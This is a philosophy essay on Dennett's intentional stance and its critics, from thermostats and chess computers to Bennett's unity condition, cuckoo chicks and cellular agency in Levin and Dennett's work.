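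The overtrained rat is the most difficult case. While it keeps pressing in the devaluation test, it gets no new evidence that pressing has become a mistake, and it does respond to feedback once the sickening food returns. On the omission schedule, however, rats with long training failed to adjust, so practice had made them worse at responding to at least one kind of error. Elzinga can say that they regulate their pressing less than they once did, and so know less well how to get food.

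Coutureau and Killcross's experiment suggests that overtrained rats could still act by the more flexible method, although habit normally controlled their behaviour. If, as on Turman's revision, knowing how requires only the ability to follow such a method under some conditions, these rats knew how to get food even when they acted from habit. An intellectualist can reach a similar conclusion, because the rats had kept their information about the food.

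On Elzinga's account, an ant may have knowledge-how when it navigates by learned views but not when it navigates by path integration. An ant that learns the views along its route can improve its later trips by replacing a poor memory with a better one. The experiment with stilts does not show such correction in path integration, because the ants could become accurate again without adjusting how they measure distance. Yet path integration provides some of the best evidence that an insect represents where its nest is. If ants cannot recalibrate it, then by Elzinga's standard it gives them an accurate representation without knowledge-how. By the same standard, the model-free learner has knowledge-how without representing its goal.

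## How the intentional stance explains and predicts behaviour

Someone who takes the intentional stance towards a system asks what a rational agent would do in its position, and expects the system to do that. This prediction doesn't depend on what is inside the system or how it learned, whereas most accounts of knowledge-how depend on one or the other. In 1971 Dennett compared the intentional stance with two other ways of predicting behaviour, the physical stance and the design stance, by applying all three to a chess-playing computer.

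### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Suppose a player attacks the computer's queen with a pawn and wants to know how the computer will reply.

To use the physical stance, she would need to know the machine's exact physical state, the electrical signal her move produced and the laws of physics. She could then trace the signal through every circuit to work out which move the machine would print. This method always works in principle and can even predict a breakdown, but in practice there are far too many variables. People therefore take this stance toward a computer only in simple cases, such as when someone has unplugged it.

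To use the design stance, she would ignore the materials and follow the program's instructions by hand to find the move the computer is designed to make. That prediction fails if the machine malfunctions, for instance because a memory chip has overheated. The method is also impractical for a good chess program. Dennett remarked that by 1971 the best ones were already too complex for their own designers to predict this way.

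To use the intentional stance, she needs only the rules, the position and some assumptions about the computer's goals and information. She assumes that it has the goal of keeping its valuable pieces and the information that a pawn is attacking its queen. A rational player would move the queen or take the pawn, so she expects one of those moves. This takes her a few seconds, but it is riskier. The prediction can fail if the computer malfunctions, or if its program runs perfectly but is badly written. She may also have missed a better move, such as giving up the queen to force checkmate.

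The intentional stance narrows the choice of moves even when it does not pick out a single one. A typical position allows many legal moves, but Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, suggests that perhaps half a dozen have any merit. The player can also change stances to suit her purpose, using the intentional stance to play against the computer, the design stance to improve its program and the physical stance to repair it.

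### From beliefs and desires to an action

*True Believers* sets out the intentional stance as a procedure:

1. Treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what desires it ought to have, on the same basis.
4. Predict that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs.

The main rule for attributing beliefs is to credit the system with every truth that its experience has made available and that matters to its interests. Someone who has spent an hour in a room normally knows where the door is, but not the ratio of people wearing glasses to people wearing trousers. A false belief needs a special explanation. For example, a man may believe there is a snake on the next bar stool because he seems to see one there.

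The basic desires include survival, food, comfort and freedom from pain, and whatever the system believes is the best way to get them. A strange or harmful desire needs a special explanation too.

In an example from Dennett's 1971 paper, a mouse sees a cat waiting at one mousehole and cheese at another. Suppose the cat is on the left and the cheese is on the right. The mouse ought to believe this, because it has seen both and both matter to it. It also ought to want to eat and to avoid cats. Going right satisfies both desires and going left satisfies neither, so we can predict that the mouse will go right without knowing anything about its brain or training.

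An observer can also use the procedure to work out what would change the prediction. Suppose there were cheese at both holes and a screen hid the cat from the mouse. The mouse would then have no reason to believe a cat was there, so an observer should not expect it to avoid the left, even though going left would be a disaster.

Dennett thought that if the mouse can see the cat and goes left anyway, observers first adjust the beliefs or desires they have ascribed to it, perhaps by supposing that it didn't notice the cat. They question whether the agent is rational at all only when such adjustments keep failing. In extreme cases, they give up the intentional stance and rely on what they know of the individual's habits.

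### The boy who gives the wrong change

The philosopher Stephen Stich thinks this is not how people treat ordinary mistakes. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, an essay from the early 1980s, Stich (2011) describes buying lemonade from a neighbourhood boy who gives him too little change. His first thought is that the boy is not yet good at sums, rather than that the boy thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat him out of two cents.

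This is a problem for Dennett because an ideally rational agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs, and so never gets a sum wrong. If only such agents have beliefs, it makes no sense to say that the boy miscalculated. Yet people constantly say such things and use them to excuse and blame one another. Stich imagines an engineer, Oscar, who fails to prevent an explosion. His data logically implied a warning sign, but nobody could have worked this out until a mathematician proved a new theorem six months later. Oscar has a good excuse because he did not believe everything his data implied.

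Dennett sometimes defended the assumption of rationality by arguing that natural selection should produce creatures that mostly believe what they ought to. Stich answers that natural selection favours useful beliefs, which need not be true. An animal that falls ill after one meal and then avoids every similar food may form many false beliefs about poison and be safer as a result.

A better defence is to treat perfect rationality as a starting point, which one then "revises downward as circumstances dictate" (*True Believers*). A customer can then expect the boy to make mistakes, especially with awkward sums. Dennett adds that when people are irrational, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe. Suppose the lemonade costs 12 cents and the boy gives 11 cents in change for a quarter. He seems to think the change is right, but he knows what each coin is worth and would probably correct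 himself if he counted again. It may be a mistake to insist that he had one particular false belief, such as that 25 minus 12 is 11.

That is plausible about the details of the boy's mistake, but Stich needs only the claim that the boy miscalculated. His objection succeeds against any version of the stance that demands ideal rationality, though not against the weakened version. Stich also objects that people measure others against themselves rather than against an ideal. This would explain why familiar mistakes are easy to describe in terms of beliefs while bizarre ones are not. His account suits the lemonade seller well but a chess computer less well, because a player who expected a stronger opponent to make the same mistakes she makes would soon lose.

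### What makes an ascription true

In 1971 Dennett set aside the question of whether the chess computer really had beliefs. Ten years later, *True Believers* holds that any system is a believer in the fullest sense if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and extensively. The system believes a particular proposition if the most predictive interpretation of the system includes that belief. Observers can choose whether to take the stance, but whether it would succeed is an objective matter.

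The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a difficulty for this view by imagining Martians who know so much physics that they can predict every human movement from the physical stance. They never need to think of people as having beliefs, so it might seem that people are believers only from the point of view of less intelligent observers.

Dennett replied that the Martians would miss something real. They could predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords would move as he ordered 500 shares of General Motors. But they would not see that he could have placed the order in countless other ways, or that someone else could have placed it, with the same effect on the market. All these possible events are orders for 500 shares, but a description of particles does not group them together.

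He also imagined a contest between a Martian and a human. They both overhear Mrs Gardner on the telephone with her husband. She repeats that he will be home within the hour with his boss, and asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop outside and that two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same thing, but only by calculating the path of every vehicle on the way, including one that nearly hits the husband's car five miles from the house. The human's success would look like magic to the Martian. The human can ignore the route and the traffic because a man who wants to bring home wine will usually find some way to do it.

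The example strongly supports the view that people's behaviour has a pattern that can be described only in terms of beliefs and desires. It does not show that the brain contains a separate state for each belief, as Fodor thought, which Dennett regarded as a further empirical claim. In 1981 he expected some loose version of that claim to prove correct, because he could think of no other way for a finite brain to control so many kinds of behaviour. Language was the only known system of representation that could be extended without limit from a few parts.

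### Finding a pattern in noise

Critics asked what it meant to call such a pattern real. Dennett (1991) answered in *Real Patterns* with six images, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. A program alternated ten black dots with ten white ones along each row, starting with black, which produced five black bars. It also changed some of the dots at random. The bars are almost perfect in the image where it changed 1 percent of the dots and have disappeared in the one where it changed half.

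Dennett counts a pattern as real if the data can be described more briefly than by listing every dot, even if nobody has noticed the pattern. Sending the colour of each dot separately takes 900 bits, so the pattern is real if a description of the bars and a list of exceptions take fewer than 900 bits together. Data are random if no description is shorter than the full list of dots.

Information theory shows how much one can save. If the program changes each dot with probability p, then on average the exceptions take at least

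900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)]

bits, in addition to a short description of the bars. For the noise levels in Dennett's images, this gives:

| Dots changed | Bits needed for the exceptions |
|---|---|
| 1% | 73 |
| 10% | 422 |
| 25% | 730 |
| 33% | 823 |
| 50% | 900 |

The saving shrinks as the noise grows, and at 50 percent it disappears. Giving that image a short name, such as "F", would not help because, as Dennett points out, a system with a name for every possible image of 900 dots would need names 900 bits long.

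A pattern can be worth using even when it is noisy. Suppose Jones bets a dollar at even odds on the colour of each new dot and follows the bars. With 25 percent noise he wins three bets in four, so he can expect to make 50 dollars from 100 bets. Brown has found some order in the noise and is wrong only 5 percent of the time, so he can expect to make 90 dollars from 100 bets. But his method takes more calculation, and if Jones can place 200 bets in the time Brown takes to place 100, Jones can expect to make 100 dollars. Dennett thinks that both have found real patterns, and that choosing between them depends on how much errors matter and how much effort each method takes. The intentional stance is more like Jones's method, because it accepts more errors in return for less calculation.

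This test may admit too many patterns, since people can divide the same data into pattern and noise in many ways. The philosopher Tyler Millhouse proposed a stricter test in 2021. According to the website Geometry Matters, he argues that the more complex an interpretation a pattern requires, the less real it is likely to be. With a long enough code book, someone could read a chess game into the movements of a waterfall, but nearly all the information about the game would come from the code book. This stricter test helps Dennett because it rules out contrived interpretations without requiring beliefs to be particular things in the brain.

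### A chess player made of dots

Dennett's other illustration is the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Horton Conway. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each on or off. At every step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and any other cell turns off or stays off. A row of three cells that are on becomes a column of three. The two end cells have only one neighbour on, so they turn off, and the cells above and below the middle have three, so they turn on. At the next step the column becomes a row again.

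A group of five cells called a glider regains its shape every four steps, one cell farther along a diagonal. Someone who knows this can predict that after 400 steps the glider will be 100 cells away along that diagonal, without working out the steps in between. The prediction fails if something gets in the way. Applying the rule to every cell at each step would give the right result even then, but it takes far longer.

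Gliders and similar objects can, in principle, form a computer that runs any program, including one that plays chess. Dennett cites an estimate that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would occupy about 10 trillion cells, which would fill a screen some three kilometres across if each cell were a millimetre wide. An observer who recognised the computer as a chess player could predict its next move by looking for a good one. Otherwise she would have to calculate the states of trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps.

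This is a very good reply to anyone who thinks that only the lowest level of description is real, because someone who knew only the rule that determines everything on the grid could fail to notice that a chess game was going on. It is not a good reply to Fodor. The machine's designers would have arranged for particular streams of gliders to stand for particular pieces and moves, so anyone who looked for inner tokens in this chess player would find them.

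### Between useful fiction and inner sentences

Dennett had a different argument against Fodor, who thought that the somewhat messy pattern in people's behaviour must come from a neater pattern in their brains, much as Dennett's program printed perfect bars before it added noise. Dennett made another set of images in the opposite way, starting with dots that clustered around five positions and thinned out gradually between them. Then he repeatedly chose three dots in a vertical line and gave them all the colour of the majority. Fairly sharp bars appeared, although no step had drawn one.

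Dennett suggested that beliefs, similarly, may seem as definite as sentences only because people express them in sentences. *True Believers* makes the point about desires with a joke in which a customer orders baked beans and the waiter asks how many. If the customer names a number, it will seem that he wanted that number all along. The images show that an orderly result does not need an equally orderly cause. They don't show which kind of process the brain uses, and Dennett admitted that Fodor might be right.

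Instrumentalism, in this debate, is the view that beliefs are useful fictions for predicting behaviour, which puts it at the opposite extreme from Fodor. Dennett often seemed to accept this view and called beliefs "idealized fictions", though Stich complained that Dennett made bold claims only to take them back. In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, Fodor and Lepore quote Dennett's 1987 description of an emerging consensus that, strictly speaking, there are no beliefs, although people can hardly do without talking about them.

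By 1991 Dennett called his view "mild realism" and compared beliefs to centres of gravity. Taking a chair apart will not reveal its centre of gravity, but engineers can calculate where it is, and they can get it wrong. Dennett contrasted his view with that of Richard Rorty, for whom the patterns we describe as beliefs exist only from the point of view of the people who use them. If that were so, Dennett argued, talk of beliefs would be no better than astrology. But people can win bets by predicting what others will do from their beliefs, whereas astrologers have got rich only by selling their predictions, not by betting on them. Paul Churchland agreed that predictions based on beliefs work but expected neuroscience to replace them with something better. Dennett answered that a more accurate method might be too cumbersome for anyone to want.

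Dennett's realism is weakest when two interpretations conflict. Suppose Brown and Jones ascribe somewhat different beliefs to a woman called Ella. Each predicts her behaviour well, each succeeds in some cases where the other fails, and neither can improve by studying the failures. Dennett holds that there may be no deeper fact about which of them has described her real beliefs, even if they disagree about whether she will take her own life. Their interpretations differ more than the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, to which Donald Davidson had compared such alternatives, because those scales never lead to different forecasts. If Dennett is right, beliefs are less determinate than temperatures. Many people will find that hard to accept about their own beliefs, although it follows naturally from the idea that two patterns can fit the same noisy data.

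Bayne (2024), in *The stories of Daniel Dennett*, an essay written after Dennett's death that year, reports that critics still regard mild realism as realism in name only. Bayne finds the view powerful and elegant, but thinks that some of Dennett's late remarks count against it. In 2023 Dennett wrote that people find it almost impossible not to take the intentional stance toward ChatGPT and similar systems, and Bayne points out that this does not settle whether these systems have beliefs. That is true, but in Dennett's theory, whether a system has beliefs depends on how well the stance predicts its behaviour, not on how tempting the stance is.

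Bayne also disputes the common opinion that Dennett based his philosophy of mind on science. He thinks Dennett's account of belief came mainly from armchair reflection on what people mean by "belief", in the tradition of Ryle. Williams and Barwich emphasise Dennett's naturalism more, the view that philosophy must be continuous with the natural sciences, and argue that critics have often misunderstood it. Bayne seems right on the narrower matter of belief, because the arguments about Martians and dots do not rely on any discovery about the brain.

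### Look-up tables and puppets

The intentional stance requires little knowledge of a system's internal workings, so Dennett allowed them to vary a great deal. Stich recounts Dennett's example of a woman, Mary, and two robots that act just as she does. One robot's program closely matches Mary's way of thinking, while the other's uses quite different methods. Dennett held that all of Mary's beliefs can be ascribed to both robots with equal success.

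The philosopher Ned Block described an extreme case in 1981, an imaginary machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up its replies. Its programmers have listed every possible conversation of a certain length in which one side talks sensibly. Whatever someone types, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. An observer could predict its replies by treating it as an intelligent speaker, but Block thought the only intelligence involved was the programmers'.

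Nobody could build this machine. If a person could make any of 1,000 remarks at each of 20 turns, the table would need about 10⁶⁰ entries, some ten billion times the number of atoms in the earth. *True Believers* stresses this combinatorial explosion and argues that any system that copes with it must have efficient principles of internal organisation. So in practice, many successful predictions from the intentional stance are good evidence that a system is not a look-up table.

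Dennett, however, treated predictability as more than evidence of belief. He said that being predictable in this way is all there is to being a believer, which implies that Block's machine would have beliefs if it existed. He could accept this consequence, but it is hard to believe. He could instead require that a believer produce its behaviour in some suitable way, but he would then give up the claim that predictability is enough. Block's objection therefore still counts against Dennett's definition, though it gives little reason to avoid using the stance on systems that could actually exist.

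In 1983, Christopher Peacocke gave the example of a human body with radio equipment in place of a brain. A computer on Mars controls all the body's movements, so it behaves just as a person would. The intentional stance predicts its behaviour very well, but Peacocke denied that the body has beliefs.

Dennett (2007), in *Intentional Systems Theory*, replied that whether the body is a believer depends on what the computer controls. If the computer runs only this body, then the body belongs to a real believer whose brain is on Mars. If it runs many bodies and coordinates them for its own ends, then the computer is the believer and the bodies are its puppets. This is a good answer. Discovering a common controller would also improve an observer's predictions, since she would expect the puppets to cooperate in ways that separate people would not, and to all collapse if someone jammed the radio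 signal.

The reply also deals with a related objection from Stich. Dennett had conceded that if we discovered some people were puppets of Martians, this would upset our view of them as believers. Stich asked why it should, if the puppets were still predictable. Dennett can now say that the discovery reveals a larger system, which the stance predicts better. However, Peacocke's computer works from a vast list of what a person would do in each situation. If it only consults this list, locating the beliefs on Mars raises the problem of Block's machine again.

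### Can a pattern cause anything?

People usually suppose that Mrs Gardner's husband stops at a shop because he wants wine. But if his desire is only a pattern in his behaviour, it may seem that his neurons alone make him stop. *It Is What You Think* describes a general form of this worry, which Fodor called "epiphobia". The worry is that a brain state could apparently have had the same effects even if it had not been about wine or anything else.

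Dennett attributes the objection to too narrow an idea of causation. He asks the reader to imagine a sign saying "Free Lunch" in a restaurant window in New York, and the same sign in Tokyo. It will draw a bigger crowd in New York, where more passers-by understand it. Changing the colour or the lettering makes less difference than changing what people take the sign to mean. An experimenter could test this as she would any other cause, by varying one thing at a time. In Tokyo, for instance, she could put up a sign in Japanese and see whether the crowd grew.

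The comparison with centres of gravity need not undermine this answer, even though a centre of gravity does not push or pull anything. Putting heavy luggage on the roof of a bus raises the bus's centre of gravity and can make it tip over on a bend. Many arrangements of luggage would have the same result, and what they have in common is how high they raise the centre of gravity. It is natural to say that the bus tipped over because its centre of gravity was too high, even though every force acted on a particular part of the bus.

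Dennett's reply succeeds if a cause is something that makes a systematic difference to what happens. It will not satisfy someone who thinks a cause must also be a distinct part of the mechanism, as Fodor did when he required an inner token for every desire. But that requirement would rule out many ordinary explanations as well as those that mention beliefs. For example, a traffic jam can make someone late, although it is only a pattern in the positions and speeds of cars.

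## Applying the intentional stance to thermostats, bacteria and cells

A thermostat's behaviour, unlike that of Mrs Gardner's husband, is easy to predict without mentioning beliefs or desires. The computer scientist John McCarthy nevertheless argued that thermostats have beliefs, and Dennett was willing to talk that way too. Their critics replied that any theory with this result must be wrong.

### The thermostat as a believer

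In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) described a thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the setting, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves the heat alone. He ascribed to it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or all right, and one goal, that the room should be all right. The thermostat has no opinion about whether the heat is on or who won the battle of Waterloo, and it doesn't believe that it has beliefs.

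McCarthy admitted that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat, and that he was partly trying to provoke people. But he thought ascribing beliefs to a machine was legitimate whenever it expressed the same information about the machine as it would about a person. Such descriptions can also help with repairs. When it was too hot upstairs in his house, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there, or whether the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. Neither had made a mistake; a controller had tried to turn off the hot water but couldn't, because a valve was stuck.

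A plumber could have drawn up the same list of faults from the design stance, by asking which sensor might be misreading and which valve might not be closing. McCarthy also pointed out that thermostats measure temperature in many different ways, while the same few beliefs can be ascribed to all of them. A description of a bending metal strip doesn't apply to a digital thermostat, but the design stance also covers both kinds, since engineers design both to switch the heating when the temperature crosses a limit.

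John Searle thought McCarthy's claim showed what was wrong with much thinking about artificial intelligence. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) asked what it would take for a "hunk of metal on the wall" to have real beliefs, which can be strong or weak, anxious or secure. He said he was asserting without argument that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that denies this is false. If thermostats had beliefs, he held, minds would be everywhere, and the theory could not explain how minds differ from thermostats and livers.

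Searle thought people describe tools in mental terms because tools are extensions of human purposes. He later called this as-if intentionality. Murphy (2014), in a blog post, quotes one of Searle's examples, a carburettor that "knows" when to enrich the fuel mixture. Searle distinguished this figure of speech from the derived intentionality of a sentence, which really does mean something, but only because people use it to mean that.

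In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, McCarthy (1980) answered that he does not ascribe beliefs to telephones or light switches, but only to systems about which someone's knowledge is easiest to express in terms of beliefs. For example, a child can understand why the furnace goes off if told that a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot. McCarthy also compared thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody would need a number system just to count sets with one member or none, but a number system should still include 0 and 1.

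The comparison is a good reason to include simple cases in a theory of belief that already works for complicated ones. But it doesn't meet Searle's demand for a way to tell minds from other things, because the easiest description depends on who is giving it. The child may find it easiest to say that the candle fools the thermostat, while an engineer would talk about a warm metal strip.

### The lectern and the enriched thermostat

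In *True Believers*, Dennett applied the intentional stance to even less promising things. He wrote that a clam that believes there is danger about keeps its shell closed until it is convinced the danger has passed, and that where spring storms come late, growers should plant apple varieties that are cautious about concluding that it is spring. An electrician had told him that lightning wants to find the best way to ground but can be tricked into taking a second-best path.

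Even if the stance works for lightning, it doesn't help predict the behaviour of everything. Dennett's example was a lectern in a lecture hall. Someone could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, and the lectern does. Dennett argued that the stance adds no predictive power here, because everyone already knew the lectern would stay put.

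This excludes the lectern, but it seems to exclude the thermostat too, at least for anyone who knows how a thermostat works. The second part of Dennett's answer explains what a thermostat would need to have beliefs about its room. An ordinary thermostat's states have very little content. One could say that it takes something to be too low and acts to raise it, but nothing inside the device specifies that this something is the temperature of a room. The same switching device could control the water level in a tank if it were connected to a float and a pump, and its internal states would be the same.

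Dennett then imagined giving the thermostat more ways to sense and act. It might have an eye to see whether people were shivering, work out that a building in Winnipeg in December is probably cold, buy fuel from the cheapest dealer and check the weather stripping. With each addition, there are fewer things the device could control without its states changing. If someone connected this thermostat to a water tank, its eye would detect no shivering people and its fuel orders would have no effect on the water. Dennett concluded that, with enough additions, its states would be about heat and that particular room. He thought there was no single step at which the device would begin to represent the world.

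Dennett's appeal to the number of connections a thing has with its surroundings is a good answer to the worry that minds would be everywhere, since few things have so many. It wouldn't satisfy Searle, who discussed a similar proposal in 1980. He imagined a robot with a camera and moving limbs, with himself inside, following rules for manipulating symbols. Some of the symbols come from the camera and others move the limbs, but he doesn't know this and understands nothing except the rules. Searle concluded that adding senses and limbs to a program does not produce understanding. He and Dennett therefore disagree about whether any arrangement of such connections could be enough, not just about how many a thermostat has.

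### Bennett's unity condition

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett agreed with much of Dennett's view but wanted a stricter rule for when to use the stance. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (Bennett, 1993) asks why anyone should explain an animal's behaviour by its beliefs and desires when a chemical explanation would be deeper and more precise. Bennett replies that beliefs and desires can group together behaviours that chemistry would not. If we used them only because we often don't know the chemistry, they would be a stopgap.

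He calls this the unity condition, and Bennett's *Folk-Psychological Explanations* states it most fully. Ascribing a goal G to a system is justified only if there is a class of its behaviours such that

- on each occasion, the system did what it did because it thought this was the way to get G, and
- no single mechanistic generalization covers the whole class.

A mechanistic generalization links one kind of sensory input to one kind of movement. The inputs and movements can vary only in a few measurable respects, such as direction or distance.

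Bennett concludes that it is false to ascribe a goal to the thermostat, even if doing so interests philosophers. Someone might say that the thermostat does what it can to keep the room close to 68 degrees Fahrenheit. But its switch closes whenever its temperature falls to 66 and opens whenever it rises to 70, and that one generalization covers everything it does. Similarly, he thinks people would say, "Oh, so that's all it was!" if they found that a simple link between a fly's position and the direction of a chameleon's tongue explained how the chameleon catches flies.

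*E. coli* is a slightly harder case, because it swims toward many different chemicals and detects them with several kinds of receptor. But Bennett classifies inputs by how they affect the creature, and these receptors all control the enzyme CheA, which changes how often the cell tumbles. So the cell's swimming toward food fails the condition, as does the magnetic bacterium's swimming. However, *E. coli* also has other ways to feed itself, such as switching on genes for taking in and breaking down lactose when lactose is available and better sugars are not. No single mechanism of the kind Bennett describes covers both this and swimming. Bennett treats the condition as a matter of degree, so he could place the bacterium just above the thermostat.

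A mammal looking for food easily passes Bennett's test. It may run, dodge, climb, dig, swim or keep still, using different muscles, and it responds to many kinds of sight, smell and sound. The common feature of these situations is evidence that something the animal can do will bring it food. This lets us predict that it will go after a rabbit somehow, which no list of reflexes would let us do. Because animals make mistakes, Bennett also includes situations that only seem to the animal like ones in which it could get food, so a fox digging at an empty burrow still counts as looking for food.

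Christopher Peacocke objected that a creature might have only one way of catching flies and still be trying to catch them. Bennett replied that this is not obvious if the creature always responds to one kind of stimulus with one kind of movement. If it makes the same movement in response to many different signs of a fly, it meets the condition. Donald Davidson took Bennett to mean that an animal could lose its beliefs when scientists discovered a single mechanism. But Bennett's condition depends on whether such a mechanism exists, not on its discovery.

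Simply counting mechanisms raises a further problem. A building may have a thermostat that keeps the occupants warm and sprinklers that protect them from fire. No single mechanism does both, but it would be odd to say that the building wants to keep its occupants alive. The sprinklers don't help when the boiler fails. A fox that can't get into a burrow by one entrance may try another, so its methods can replace one another. Bennett's prediction that the animal will go after the rabbit "somehow" depends on this substitution, and the condition works better if it requires that the methods can be substituted in this way.

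Bennett thinks that Dennett needs the unity condition and sometimes seems to rely on it, as when Dennett says that a much too simple mechanical explanation counts against an intentional one. The condition also fits Dennett's account of real patterns, because describing a thermostat in terms of beliefs is no shorter than describing when it switches. Dennett could accept the condition without changing much of his view, because it mostly concerns how a system behaves in different situations and doesn't require inner sentences. His definition of a believer already requires extensive predictions, and there is little to predict about a thermostat.

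Dennett would have to give up the idea that a thermostat is literally a believer of the simplest kind. Bennett would also like him to stop using the word "stance", because it suggests that people are free to ascribe beliefs to whatever they like. The remaining disagreement is mainly about whether thermostats are the simplest believers or not believers at all, and little else in Dennett's theory depends on that.

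### Reasons that the animal does not have

The common cuckoo lays its eggs in the nests of smaller birds. The cuckoo chick usually hatches first, and while it is still blind and naked it works the host's eggs onto its back and pushes them over the edge of the nest. Dennett used this behaviour to illustrate what he called a free-floating rationale. There is a good reason for the chick to remove the eggs, because its foster parents will then bring all the food to it, but the chick does not have this reason in mind. Natural selection favoured cuckoos that behaved this way without anyone having to think of the reason.

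A thermostat also switches the heating for a reason it doesn't have, but in this case its designers had the reason. Lightning takes a short path to the ground, but this serves no purpose.

Someone could correctly predict that the cuckoo chick will push out the eggs by treating it as a rational agent that wants food and believes the eggs will hatch into competitors. This approach would probably fail if an experimenter supplied more food than several chicks could eat. A chick that removed the eggs to get more food would then have no reason to do so, but a chick with an inherited response to objects in the nest would still push them out. If food remained plentiful for many generations, natural selection might weaken the response. Getting more food therefore explains how the behaviour evolved, but it doesn't guide what an individual chick does. A rat that stops pressing a lever when its food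 turns bad is different, because the value of the food affects what the rat does.

Dennett later called such cases "competence without comprehension". The chick is competent at getting rid of its rivals but doesn't understand that they are rivals. He thought people too readily assume that anything that behaves cleverly must understand what it is doing. In his view, understanding is itself made up of many competences that involve little or no understanding. If he is right, crediting the chick with a small amount of human insight can't explain its success.

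An article in Quanta Magazine (2026) draws a similar contrast using a hare. The hare's genes may make it cautious, but whether it runs, hides or fights depends on the situation and on what it has learned. The article describes one view that agency is the ability to set such immediate goals and act to achieve them. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell defines agency as the capacity to act for one's own reasons. By that definition, the cuckoo chick does not exercise agency when it removes its rivals, although it might in other things it does.

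Dennett also used natural selection to answer people who think that human beliefs have a meaning of their own while a machine's states get theirs from its makers. He argued that human intentionality is derived too, because natural selection designed people. According to Bennett, Dennett even held that we can identify an animal's beliefs only if we know what it evolved to do. Bennett replies that people ascribed beliefs for centuries before anyone thought of evolution by natural selection. In his view, what an animal believes depends on how it does and would behave in various surroundings, however it came to be that way. This is a strong objection to making evolution part of the concept of belief, but it is compatible with Dennett's account of why the cuckoo chick pushes out the eggs.

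Biologists often explain evolved behaviour as though the animal had worked out the reason for it. Okasha's example is female rats that kill their malformed offspring. A biologist might say that the rats know the offspring won't survive and don't want to waste resources on them. Okasha asks whether such statements are literally true, reflect a human bias that science should get rid of, or serve as a heuristic that helps research even if they aren't literally true.

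If a rat kills its offspring, the killing alone is poor evidence that it knows anything about their chances of survival, since an unusual smell might be enough to trigger it. But thinking about what a rational rat would do could help a biologist work out when such behaviour should evolve. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Okasha argues that this way of thinking suits an organism only if its traits have evolved to serve one overall goal. It works less well when some genes spread at the expense of the rest of the organism. Dennett is more willing to say that the reasons for the behaviour are real and that biologists discover them, but neither of them needs to suppose that the rat has those reasons in mind.

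Okasha's discussion of function suggests that the division between an empty nest as the chick's goal and more food as the function of its behaviour is less clear than it looks. If getting more food helped cuckoos to survive, so did emptying the nest, because that was how they got more food. Choosing one effect in such a chain as *the* function is partly a matter of convention.

### Cells as agents

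In *Cognition all the way down* (Levin and Dennett, 2020), an essay for the magazine Aeon, Dennett and the biologist Michael Levin applied the stance to the cells and tissues that make up larger organisms. They argued that biologists should regard these as agents with agendas, even if unthinking ones. On this view, a cell "decides" where to go, which signals to release and which other cells to stick to. They argued that bioengineers who treat cells as "dumb bricks" will have to control every step of building an organ, and will fail. They also argued that what cells can understand is limited.

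They classify agents by the size of their goals. A single cell keeps conditions steady in a region about its own size and has little memory or ability to anticipate. Tissues, animals and ant colonies can pursue larger goals. They don't mean anything mysterious by "goals", since engineers have built machines with goals since the beginning of cybernetics.

The best evidence comes from development. Levin's *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (2019) describes tadpoles that experimenters had altered so that their eyes, jaws and other parts formed in the wrong positions. The tadpoles still developed into frogs with largely normal faces, because the parts moved along unusual paths and stopped when they reached roughly the right arrangement. Similarly, a tail grafted onto a salamander's side gradually turns into a limb.

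In another example, kidney tubules normally have about ten cells around their circumference. When researchers made the cells abnormally large, single cells bent around themselves and formed tubules of the same diameter. This example comes closest to meeting Bennett's unity condition, because two different mechanisms produce one result. Someone could have predicted that result by expecting tubules of a certain diameter, but not by knowing only how cells normally join up.

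These examples show persistence and plasticity, Ernest Nagel's two marks of goal-directed behaviour, but they don't show that the tissue has anything like a desire. Nagel used the development of a tadpole into a frog to argue against explaining all goal-directedness by analogy with wanting. He saw no useful sense in which the tadpole's genetic material resembles a belief or desire, and Okasha thinks his position is strong. Levin can accept this because he uses "goal" as engineers do, for the state that a feedback system acts to bring about.

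It is less clear whether anything in the tadpole represents a normal face. Each part might respond only to signals from its neighbours and stop when those signals balance, much as a slime mould can find the shortest path through a maze without representing the maze. Experiments on flatworms provide some evidence for a stored target. Levin and other researchers briefly disrupted the connections through which cells exchange electrical and chemical signals in flatworms that had been cut. Some of the worms grew a head at each end, and when they were cut again later without the treatment, they grew two heads again. This suggests that the treatment lastingly changed the form the tissue returns to. But turning a thermostat's dial also lastingly changes the temperature the room returns to, so the result doesn't show that flatworm tissue has beliefs about heads.

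### Agency without cognition

Fermín Fulda (2017), in *Natural Agency*, argues that people who call bacteria cognitive and people who call them mere machines both wrongly assume that an agent must have cognition. Fulda thinks agency only requires a system to respond as a whole to affordances, the opportunities and dangers that its surroundings hold for it. In Fulda's view, a bacterium does this flexibly enough to be an agent, but it isn't a cognitive agent because it lacks people's open-ended ability to respond to reasons.

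This describes *E. coli* well. The whole cell swims, and its behaviour generally helps it live, but it can't consider whether an attractant is worth pursuing. If Fulda is right, Levin and Dennett's examples could show that cells are agents without showing cognition all the way down. The intentional stance would also have a smaller role, because we could describe what a bacterium's surroundings offer it without ascribing beliefs to it.

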